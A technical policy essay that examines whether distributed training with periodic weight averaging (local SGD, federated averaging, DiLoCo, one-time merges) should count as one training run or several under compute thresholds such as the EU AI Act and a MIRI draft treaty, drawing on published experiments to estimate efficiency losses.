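# Synchronization Frequency as a Test for Whether Distributed Training Is One Run or Several

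## Training runs, compute thresholds and the problem of counting

Developers and regulators measure the arithmetic used to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. The largest models of 2025 took more than 1e25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). Several laws impose duties based on this total because it roughly tracks how capable the finished model will be. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, would ban any training run above a set figure. Enforcing such a ban requires determining where one training run stops and the next begins. This used to be obvious, but it is less clear now that developers can train copies of a model on separate groups of chips and combine the copies only occasionally.

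If a rule limits each training run to 1e24 FLOP, a developer who wants a model that needs 3.6e24 FLOP could divide the training among four groups of chips, called workers. Each worker trains a full copy of the model on a quarter of the data and uses 0.9e24 FLOP, ten percent less than the limit. The developer then averages the four copies into one model, a step known as a merge. This is one run of 3.6e24 FLOP, far over the limit, if we add up all the computation behind the final model, but four compliant runs if we count each worker separately. The developer could also average the copies every month, every few hundred steps or at every step, and these schedules differ only in degree.

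### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. In each optimizer step, the chips process a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and compute how far off the predictions were. They then calculate the gradient, which lists how the error would change with a small change in each individual weight. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. With batches of 15 million tokens, a run over 15 trillion tokens takes a million steps. Developers periodically save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, to test the model or to restart after a failure.

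No single chip could finish this in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands. One common method is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and each process a different share of the data. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give it a central place, because the newer methods of training over long distances build on it. In the ordinary version the groups exchange their gradients at every step and average them before any weight changes. With four groups and gradients g1 to g4, the simplest optimizer makes this update to every copy:

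new weights = old weights − learning rate × (g1 + g2 + g3 + g4) / 4

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the four shares of the batch are equal in size, the averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of the whole batch. All four copies therefore hold the same weights after each step. Apart from rounding errors, the result is what one large machine would have produced, so this would be counted as one training run rather than four.

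The equivalence no longer holds once the groups average less often. Between exchanges, each worker takes local steps, which use no information from the other workers, and the copies drift apart. Newer algorithms tolerate considerable drift. Kryś and colleagues report that these algorithms often reduce the intensity of synchronization by a factor of up to 500. At the extreme, the workers exchange nothing until they have all finished, and their copies are then merged once.

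### Estimating the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual estimate of training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Machine-learning papers tend to write N instead of P, so the estimate is also known as 6ND. The factor of six comes from the operations needed for each parameter and token, which are about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction and about four more to compute the gradient.

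The model in the example has 40 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, so

6 × 4e10 × 1.5e13 = 3.6e24 FLOP.

Each worker trains all 40 billion parameters but sees only 3.75 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 4e10 × 3.75e12 = 0.9e24 FLOP. To stay under the limit with one undivided run, a developer would have to stop training the same model at about 4.2 trillion tokens. These sizes are realistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of the MIRI draft, puts DeepSeek-V3 at 3e24 FLOP and counts it among the models near the state of the art in August 2025.

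The formula is an approximation for standard language models. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed the chips reached. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% above or below the reported figure under either method. If a treaty allowed the same error, a worker that reported 0.9e24 could have used anywhere from 0.63e24 to 1.17e24, so its report would not establish that it had stayed below 1e24.

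A bigger problem than imprecision is that neither method gives a reason to add the four workers' totals together and leave out a fifth worker's. Under both methods, the four totals sum to 3.6e24 whether the workers exchange weights every second or once a year.

### Why rules count compute, and where the limits stand

Compute is a crude basis for regulation, as its proponents mostly admit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for using it anyway. First, capability has risen fairly regularly with compute. Second, developers can estimate a model's training compute before they build it and know the amount before they release it. Third, outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially check the amount without seeing trade secrets. Fourth, compute costs money, so a threshold applies to the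 developers with the most resources. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the resulting system's abilities, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict those abilities in advance.

Training compute has become a worse proxy for ability. Erben and colleagues note that some models gain ability by reasoning longer during use, some train on text written by other models, and some are updated so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one. They would use thresholds only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models. Algorithms also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as training. At that rate, if the merge in the example lost nothing, the step from 1e24 to 3.6e24 would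 be worth about fourteen months of algorithmic progress. That is a serious loophole in an agreement meant to hold for decades, though its size is known.

The compute thresholds written into law so far are much higher than those in the MIRI draft. California set its thresholds in SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for developers of the largest models.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence above it | Status |
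|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and report incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 1e26 | Duties to publish safety information and report critical incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
| MIRI draft, Strict Threshold | 1e24 | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, Strict Post-training Threshold | 1e23 | Ban on further training of this size for existing models | Proposal |
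| MIRI draft, Monitored Threshold | 1e22 | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Proposal |

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, left the European threshold in place. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but not those for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests for information to about thirty AI companies, according to *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The same article quotes Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, who expects hundreds of models to pass 1e25 in the next few years.

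The example, at 3.6e24 FLOP, stays below both of these legal thresholds, but the AI Act would still apply if the developer put the model on the European market. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model that can generate language as a general-purpose model once its training compute exceeds 1e23 FLOP, and the provider of such a model must supply technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. One worker's 0.9e24 FLOP also exceeds 1e23, so it makes no difference there whether the training counts as one run or four. It would make a difference under a treaty with a limit as low as MIRI's, but no treaty known to be in force defines a training run, so any future negotiators can still choose the definition. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, still presents the agreement as an example text for a deal between the United States and China that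 other countries would join later, and MIRI does not expect governments to adopt it without earlier steps.

### Splitting a run to stay under a limit

In banking law, structuring means splitting a cash deposit so that each part stays below the amount a bank must report. Kryś and colleagues similarly use "compute structuring" to describe an AI developer dividing a training run into several smaller workloads to avoid government oversight. The four workers in the example fit this description if the developer split the run because of the limit, but not if it did so because, say, one of the sites was short of electricity. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so motive is an awkward basis for a rule.

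Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that policy debates tend to treat as one. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites; they give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Decentralised training uses chips from many contributors with no central coordinator. Their nearest example is INTELLECT-1, whose workers synchronized over the internet once every 38 minutes, though they add that no project has yet eliminated central control entirely. A regulator can apply a limit to the organisation that owns a distributed run, but with a fully decentralised run it would have to decide who the developer is before asking how many runs took place. By mid-2025, decentralised training had produced models of up to about 10 billion parameters, which did worse on standard tests than other models of their size.

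Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argued early on that training across several data centres would make compute thresholds harder to enforce. He wrote *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, after the governor of California had vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. He was already sceptical of thresholds on other grounds. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more small firms, but if lawmakers raise it, they miss the small models that by then match yesterday's large ones. Training across several data centres (which he calls "decentralized" and Kryś and colleagues call "distributed") adds to the problem because 1e26 operations can be divided in many ways. His main example is a rule, then under discussion, that would have made data centres check the identity of customers who bought enough compute for a very large model.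 He argued that anyone who wanted to avoid the check could work out from the threshold how small the pieces must be, and that three or four pieces might be enough. He did not know whether training would work across data centres with different owners, or over how many sites, but he expected the methods to improve because big companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese laboratories all stood to gain from better ones.

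The news site Transformer addressed the same worry, without naming Ball, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the site that such fears were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, and a government can track their chip purchases. Firms that rent out compute already know who their large customers are and could share that information. The article adds that this reassurance may weaken as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, makes up more of the total training, because it needs fewer exchanges between chips than ordinary training.

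Transformer's reply is persuasive for the laws Ball had in mind, which set thresholds at 1e26 FLOP, but less so for a ban at 1e24. The dozen companies are those that can reach the frontier, and MIRI's limit is far below it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 1e24 by mid-2025. More than a dozen organisations could probably pay for the 3.6e24 FLOP in the example.

Heim and Pilz were also asked whether a government could find out who is training large models, which is a different question from the one the four workers raise. Suppose it can. Each worker, at 0.9e24, is ninety times over the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold, so the developer would have to report all four sub-runs in advance, open the code and data to inspection, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Those inspectors would know who was training what, and where, but they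 would still have to decide whether to add the four numbers together. Either side may withhold approval as a backstop, but a refusal would rest on the inspectors' discretion and not on the limit.

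## Periodic weight averaging, from every step to a single merge

The one-time merge is older than the schedules that average more often. When a dataset is too large for one machine, a statistician can split it across several, fit a separate model on each and average the fitted parameters. *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization* (2012) describes this as perhaps the simplest method of distributed estimation and lists work on it from 2009 and 2010. Researchers have since developed schedules between this method and averaging at every step, first for simple statistical models and much later for language models.

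### From one average to many

In 2010, Zinkevich, Weimer and colleagues applied the idea to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, in *Parallelized Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their machines trained separately and averaged their weights only once, at the end. The researchers proved that the method works for convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with one lowest region. On data from a large email service, going from one machine to ten helped much more than going from ten to a hundred. Averaging cancels errors that differ from machine to machine, but it leaves errors that all the machines share, such as not having moved far enough from the starting point.

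Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, used a single definition to cover periodic weight averaging and ordinary data-parallel training. In local SGD, several workers each take T steps of SGD, and a list of step numbers determines when they replace their weights with the average. Listing every step gives data-parallel training, and listing only the last step gives a one-time merge. The synchronization interval H is the longest gap in the list.

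Stich proved that, for strongly convex losses, the gap between averages, H, can grow with the square root of the run's length while the workers still learn as much per gradient as if they had averaged at every step. More workers or larger batches shorten the permitted gap. In the proof, the workers' mean squared distance from their common average grows at most with the square of H. This limit rises smoothly, with no value of H at which the workers become separate. It is too loose to be useful when H approaches the length of the run, and Stich says that his results do not cover a single average at the end. For nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, he cites a proof in which the gap grows only with the fourth root of the run's length.

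McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) had arrived at the same scheme while working on a different problem. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, they wanted to train models on text and photographs that stay on people's phones, where uploading is slow and computation takes almost no time by comparison. In their method, federated averaging, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data for a while, and the server averages the returned weights. Federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronized SGD.

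The server can treat the average change in the weights as if it were a gradient and pass it to its own optimizer, as in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020), instead of adopting the average directly. The original federated averaging is the special case in which the phones and the server both use SGD and the server's learning rate is 1.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, adapts this design to language models trained at several distant sites. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed it at Google DeepMind. Most earlier work had averaged at least once every 20 steps, whereas their default is once every 500. With four workers, the procedure is as follows:

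1. Copy the shared weights θ to every worker.
2. Each worker takes H local steps on its own share of the data. The inner optimizer, which makes these steps, is AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that most developers of language models use.
3. Each worker computes its change, Δi = θ − θi, where θi is its weights after the local steps. The change is the start minus the end, so it has the same sign as a gradient.
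4. The workers average their changes: Δ = (Δ1 + Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4) / 4.
5. The outer optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running sum v of past changes and fades the old ones a little each round:

   new v = μv + Δ

   new θ = θ − η(Δ + μ × new v)

6. Return to the first step with the new θ.

Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate η to 0.7 and the momentum μ to 0.9. The workers communicate only in the fourth and fifth steps, once every H local steps.

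### The two ends of the range

Suppose that the outer learning rate is 1 and there is no momentum. The outer update becomes

new θ = θ − [(θ − θ1) + (θ − θ2) + (θ − θ3) + (θ − θ4)] / 4 = (θ1 + θ2 + θ3 + θ4) / 4.

With an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum, the old weights cancel, and the new shared weights are exactly the average of the workers' weights. With any other rate and no momentum, the new weights lie on the line through the old weights and that average. A rate of 0.7 moves them 70 percent of the way from the old weights to the average.

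Now let each worker take one local step of plain SGD with learning rate α, so that θi = θ − α × gi. The average is then

new θ = θ − α × (g1 + g2 + g3 + g4) / 4,

which is the ordinary data-parallel update. McMahan and colleagues arrived at federated averaging by using this identity in the other direction. They rewrote an average of gradients as an average of weights, and then let each phone take more than one step before the average.

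Periodic averaging can first differ from data-parallel training at H = 2. Each of the four workers then computes its second gradient at the weights it reached alone, whereas in data-parallel training all four use the same weights. The resulting error depends on how far apart the workers are after one step and on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes over that distance. Each further local step adds another error of the same kind.

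When H equals the whole run, there is one round and one merge. Machine-learning researchers call averaging separately finished models "souping", and Douillard and colleagues note that DiLoCo reduces to souping when it uses plain SGD as its outer optimizer and takes a single outer step. They also describe two other methods as roughly equivalent to DiLoCo with an outer learning rate of 1. PAPA averages up to ten copies every few steps, and Branch-Train-Merge averages the copies after each has finished training on its own task.

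Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, approached the same connection from research on merging. Developers often combine models fine-tuned for different tasks by adding up their changes from a common starting model, scaling the sum and adding it back to that model. Horoi and colleagues showed that DiLoCo's outer update without momentum has the same formula. The main difference they identify is that DiLoCo repeats the cycle over many rounds, while ordinary merging performs it once, usually after longer separate training. They then replaced DiLoCo's average with merging methods designed for finished models. One of these, Iso-C, evens out how strongly the combined change moves the weights in different directions. It gave a lower loss than DiLoCo with its usual momentum. The method's success in DiLoCo suggests that merging finished models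 and synchronizing unfinished ones are the same kind of operation. A treaty that distinguishes them will need to do so by the number of merges or the time between them.

### What momentum and Adam change

The algebra is exact only for plain SGD without outer momentum, and developers of language models rarely train that way. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly as an outer update, so they added momentum. With their settings, the first outer update moves the shared weights 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times as far as the average change, overshooting the average by about a third of that change. If every later round produced the same change, momentum would build until each update moved the weights seven times as far as the average change, but real changes differ from round to round and partly cancel. A rule that defined a merge as replacing the workers' weights with their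 average would, read literally, not cover DiLoCo as published.

Outer momentum also has an effect when there is nothing to merge. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) ran DiLoCo with a single worker, which applies an outer update to its own progress every H steps. In their experiments, this worked slightly better than ordinary training. Some of the difference between DiLoCo and data-parallel training therefore does not come from dividing the work.

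Adam breaks the equivalence at H = 1. Plain SGD moves a weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam also divides by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step of standard Adam, that estimate equals the size of the current gradient, so every weight moves by about one learning rate and only the gradient's sign matters. Suppose four workers compute gradients of 5, −1, −1 and −1 for the same weight. In data-parallel training, they average the gradients to get 0.5, then lower the weight by one learning rate. If each worker instead applies Adam before the weights are averaged, one lowers the weight and three raise it, so the merged weight rises by half a learning rate.

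Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, point out that this discrepancy can arise on the first step even if all workers start from the same state and use the same kind of data. On later steps, the workers also differ because each keeps its own running estimates and never shares them. The paper also finds that the choice of inner optimizer affects how much quality a developer loses by adding workers, so H alone does not determine how closely a divided run resembles an undivided one.

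Prime Intellect, which develops software for training over the internet, has built DiLoCo into its tools. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on one of these tools, describes DiLoCo with H = 1 and an outer learning rate of 1 as roughly equivalent to data-parallel training, provided that the workers' optimizer states are similar. It describes a "continuum" of settings that starts there, along which workers communicate less often and training converges more slowly.

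Where workers synchronize at every step, there is one sharp distinction. Workers that average their gradients before the optimizer acts give the same result as one large machine, apart from rounding errors, while workers that average their weights afterwards generally do not. A treaty that drew its line there would be poorly suited to limiting large models, because it would count four workers that exchanged all their weights every few seconds as four runs.

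### A toy case with two workers

A model with a single weight θ can show what happens between averaging at every step and merging only once. On the first worker's data, the loss is ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. On the second worker's data, the loss is 2(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1 and has four times the curvature. Both workers use plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and replace their weights with the average every H steps.

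Each local step multiplies the first worker's θ by 0.9. Each local step of the second worker multiplies its distance from 1 by 0.6. If both start a round at θ, they end it at

0.9^H × θ and 1 + 0.6^H × (θ − 1).

After many rounds the average stops moving. Setting the average of the two expressions equal to θ gives this resting point:

θ = (1 − 0.6^H) / (2 − 0.9^H − 0.6^H).

| H | Resting point | Mean loss of the two workers' data |
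|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.248 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.290 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.312 |

At H = 1 the workers find the joint optimum of 0.8, the weight with the lowest mean loss. This is much nearer to the second worker's optimum because moving away from that optimum raises the loss four times as much. At H = 50 each worker has practically reached its own optimum, 0 or 1, before the merge, so the merged weight is about 0.5. The merge gives both workers equal influence, regardless of whose loss is steeper. Longer intervals barely change this result.

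The mean loss rises gradually between these two results. It increases by about half a percent from H = 1 to H = 2, and each further local step adds a little more until the effect levels off. A regulator looking for the value of H at which one run becomes two would find no abrupt change in this table.

If the two losses had equal curvature, the formula would give 0.5, the joint optimum, for every H. *Parallel SGD* (Zhang, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) shows more generally that if all the data produce quadratic losses with the same curvature, a one-time merge gives the same result as averaging at every step or on any schedule in between. Under those conditions, a rule that counted rarely synchronized workers separately would let a developer exceed the limit without worsening the training result.

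### What the toy case cannot show

Averaging models is fairly safe when the loss is convex, because the loss of the average is never higher than the mean of the individual losses. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks. Their losses have many valleys, and the average of two models in different valleys can lie on the ridge between them. McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging such models could produce an arbitrarily bad one.

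Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (w² − 1)², which has two equally good valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1. They ran 24 workers from the same starting point for 10,000 noisy steps. Averaging once at the end gave a mean loss of 0.922, close to the loss of 1 midway between the valleys. Averaging at 0.1% of the steps reduced it to 0.274, and averaging at 10% reduced it to 0.011. SGD on a single worker can solve this problem, so the high loss came from combining different solutions. The results were similar when four workers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The one-time merge was typically worse than the worst of the four workers, while averaging every ten steps did better than the best.

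The starting point also matters, although it doesn't affect the resting point in the toy case. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images, and averaged them. The average was clearly better than either network alone when both had started from the same random weights, but bad when they had started from different ones. Workers that merge only once therefore need at least a common starting point, though it can be a set of untrained random weights.

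The toy case is harsher than the standing example in one respect, because its two workers have data that favour different weights. A developer who divides 15 trillion tokens at random gives all four workers nearly the same loss to minimise. Their weights would still drift apart, but mostly because of noise from seeing the data in different batches. The toy case also describes where the workers settle after many rounds, while a language model normally stops training before it settles.

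These differences leave open whether a language model's loss rises smoothly with H. At some interval the workers might begin to settle in different valleys, and the merged model might suddenly become much worse. That interval would give negotiators a natural threshold, but they would have to find it by experiment, and it could change with the model and the optimizer.

### Three schedules for the standing example

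Suppose the four workers in the standing example each process 4 million tokens per step, for a total of 16 million. Training on all 15 trillion tokens then takes 937,500 steps. If the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, each step takes about 8.3 seconds.

The table compares ordinary data-parallel training with three schedules that merge less often. Its last column gives the compute one worker uses without information from the others.

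| Schedule | H | Time between merges | Merges in 90 days | FLOP per worker between merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | 1 | 8.3 seconds | 937,500 | 9.6e17 |
| A | 500 | 69 minutes | 1,875 | 4.8e20 |
| B | 312,500 | 30 days | 3 | 3e23 |
| C | 937,500 | 90 days | 1 | 9e23 |

The workers use 3.6e24 FLOP in total in every row. Every schedule ends with a merge, so Schedule B differs from Schedule C only in having two more merges, on days 30 and 60. If a treaty counted B as one run and C as four, whether the developer had broken a limit of 1e24 FLOP would depend on those two merges.

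Developers have already done something close to Schedule A with a smaller model. In Prime Intellect's *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), four workers in Canada, Finland and two American states trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained separately for 500 local steps at a time, which took about 67.5 minutes, and then spent about five minutes averaging. Communication took up 6.9% of the training time. According to the workshop abstract, the method uses compute less efficiently than data-parallel training over fewer steps.

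The same H can correspond to very different lengths of time. Douillard and colleagues also used 500 local steps, but their models were smaller, so the workers exchanged data every few minutes. A developer can also change H without changing how often workers merge. With batches of 32 million tokens instead of 16 million, the standing example takes half as many steps, and at the same computing speed each step lasts twice as long. Workers that merged every 69 minutes would then have an H of 250 instead of 500. A cutoff in steps can therefore classify the same training differently from a cutoff in hours.

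Schedules B and C are far outside the range that Douillard and colleagues tested. Their longest interval was 2,000 steps, and Schedule B's is 156 times as long.

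## What is lost as merges become rarer

Splitting a run under Schedule B or C would defeat a treaty's limit if the resulting model were nearly as good as one from an undivided run. If the model were useless, no developer would split a run that way, and it would hardly matter whether the treaty counted the training as one run or four. Researchers have measured the loss in quality fairly well for workers that merge every few minutes or hours, and for copies of a finished model that train a little further and merge once. A frequency cutoff would probably fall between these two cases, where there have been only a few small experiments.

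### Converting lost quality into lost compute

The efficiency factor e expresses the damage in the same unit as the limit. It compares the compute the workers used with the compute a fully synchronized run would have needed for an equally good model:

e = equivalent synchronized compute / total compute used

Suppose the four workers in the running example use 3.6e24 FLOP, and their merged model is only as good as one from a synchronized run of 2.7e24 FLOP. Then e is 0.75, and splitting the work has wasted a quarter of the compute.

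Most papers report the loss or its exponential, the perplexity. Both fall slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in either can correspond to a large difference in compute. Charles and colleagues trained their main series of models on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute was proportional to the square of the model's size. In their data-parallel runs, the loss fell roughly as N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. A developer would therefore need 1.01^(2/0.0953) = 1.23 times the compute to make up for a loss that is 1% too high, which corresponds to an e of about 0.81.

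A longer interval H and more workers can both lower e. A longer interval lets the copies drift further apart before each merge. Adding workers leaves each one with a smaller share of the data to learn from between merges, even if the interval stays the same. A frequency cutoff affects only the interval, while the compute limit determines how many workers a developer needs.

### Longer intervals

Douillard and colleagues tried six merge intervals, from 50 to 2,000 steps, on a 150-million-parameter model. They trained the model normally for 24,000 steps and then had the workers train for another 64,000, so the number of merges ranged from 1,280 down to 32. Perplexity tended to rise with the interval, but merging more often than every 500 steps brought little improvement. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the workers merged every 1,000 steps than when they merged every 50, which the researchers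 describe as a very mild degradation.

The 2.9% rise in perplexity looks less mild in terms of compute. In the same paper, a single worker reached a perplexity of 16.23, and training for eight times as many steps lowered this to 14.72. That is about 3% for each doubling of compute, so a 2.9% rise cancels the gain from using about 1.8 times as much compute. Extra compute helped so little partly because this small model had already trained on about 300 tokens per parameter. A developer could have put the extra compute to better use by training a larger model. The same applies to the standing example, which has 375 tokens per parameter.

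Charles and colleagues varied H from 1 to 300 on models of several sizes. H = 1 gave the worst results, though this setting differs from ordinary data-parallel training because DiLoCo uses two optimizers. From H = 5 upwards, the loss rose gradually with H, and less so for larger models. They conclude that developers can synchronize large models quite rarely.

Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, found that merging every 1,000 steps had only a small effect on a model with 160 million parameters but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. This is compatible with the result from Charles and colleagues, who tested intervals only up to 300 steps, but negotiators could not safely assume that larger models tolerate longer intervals. Neither study found an interval at which quality suddenly collapsed.

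### More workers

To measure the effect of more workers, Charles and colleagues kept H at 30 and divided the same amount of data among one, two, four or eight workers. The table gives the change in loss relative to data-parallel training for some of their models, and its last two columns convert their losses into e with the formula above.

| Parameters | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers | e with 4 workers | e with 8 workers |
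|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – | 0.95 | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – | 0.94 | – |

The study's main finding is that the penalty shrinks as the models grow. With four workers, however, it stops shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters. It may have levelled off, or the two largest models may have done slightly worse than they could have because Charles and colleagues predicted their settings from smaller models instead of tuning them. They also trained some models on up to 320 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio in the standing example, and saw essentially the same pattern with up to four workers.

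In Douillard and colleagues' main test, eight workers reached a perplexity of 15.02, which was worse than the 14.72 reached by a single worker that used the same compute by taking eight times as many steps. The results may seem to show the opposite effect because a single worker taking the original number of steps reached only 16.23, but that worker used one-eighth of the data and compute. Interpolation between the two single-worker results suggests that the eight workers did about as well as a single worker with 5.2 times the original compute, which gives an e of about 0.65 at H = 500.

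The comparison depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. A single worker needs eight times as long to take eight times as many steps. A data-parallel run with a batch eight times as large would finish as quickly as DiLoCo, but it reached a perplexity of only 15.30, and against that run e would be above 1. In the same series, going from 16 to 64 workers quadrupled the compute but barely changed perplexity, which went from 14.91 to 14.96.

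Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a less favourable interpretation of the results from Charles and colleagues than the table. It estimates that going from one worker to eight takes 1.5 times as much compute. If every further eightfold increase multiplied compute by 1.5 again, training with 10,000 workers would take about six times the compute of centralized training. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes far beyond the eight workers in the experiments. The result for 64 workers suggests the extrapolation could be much too optimistic, at least if the total batch grows with the number of workers.

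For four workers, the same rule gives a factor of 1.31, or an e of 0.76. The 3.6e24 FLOP in the standing example would then be worth about 2.7e24 at H = 30, compared with 3.4e24 in the table. Schedule A, with an interval of 500 steps, would probably lose more. But even with an e of 0.65, it would produce a model worth 2.3e24 FLOP, more than twice the limit of 1e24.

### Later training and larger runs

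A low loss does not guarantee that a model will do well after developers train it further to be an assistant. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, using nanochat, a small open-source training pipeline by Andrej Karpathy. They trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers and H = 100. It scored 0.179 on a combined benchmark for base models, while a data-parallel version scored 0.207.

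The gap widened after the models trained on dialogue and example answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the data-parallel model scored 33% and the DiLoCo model 25%, no better than guessing. A third model, pre-trained with DiLoCo and then trained with ordinary data parallelism, did not recover either. Acker and colleagues suggest that the workers' internal representations had drifted apart in a way later training could not repair.

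A simpler possible explanation is that DiLoCo just produced a weaker base model in this study. That model's loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher after pre-training, whereas Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight workers at H = 30. The longer interval is unlikely to account for all of the difference. Acker and colleagues also used a different mix of inner optimizers, and their settings may not have suited it. The study has no data-parallel control stopped early at the same loss, which would have shown whether DiLoCo does damage beyond weakening the base model.

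A much larger model did not collapse in this way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join or leave. By the 6ND formula, this took 4.8e23 FLOP, about an eighth of the standing example. The participants merged every 30 steps and compressed the changes they exchanged more than 146-fold. After brief fine-tuning, the model performed competitively with similar chat models.

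Before fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. These scores don't yield a value for e, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and the newer model may have benefited from better data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes.

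No larger run of this kind appears to have been published since March 2026. *Agora* (2026), which describes a later system for pre-training over the internet, also reports that copies drifted apart between averages with no measurable effect on the training loss. So the method has worked on a large model with merges at the frequent end of the range, but nobody has measured e at that size.

### One merge at the end

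Copies of a pre-trained model can be fine-tuned separately and merged only once with no apparent loss. In *lo-fi*, Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) gave several machines the same pre-trained model, fine-tuned each copy without communication, and averaged the resulting models. Their baseline used the same amount of data but exchanged gradients at every step. The merged image classifiers matched the baseline on ordinary test images and beat it on images unlike the training data. Language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also matched the baseline after further training on web text. In these experiments, e was about 1 with a single merge, the lowest possible frequency.

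One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes a model relatively little. *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared different numbers of merges for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A single merge raised its score on a chat benchmark from 2.86 to about 3.80. Further rounds helped for a while and then hurt because the model began to overfit. Models trained on a single participant's data did only slightly worse than the merged model, so a merge could not add or destroy much. In the standing example, each worker contributes what it has learned from 3.75 trillion tokens, so the merge must preserve far more.

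The fine-tuning results matter for the MIRI draft's separate limit of 1e23 FLOP on further training of existing models. A developer could split such training among several workers, merge once and perhaps lose very little. However, the experiments used much less compute than the limit allows, and the copies would drift further in longer training.

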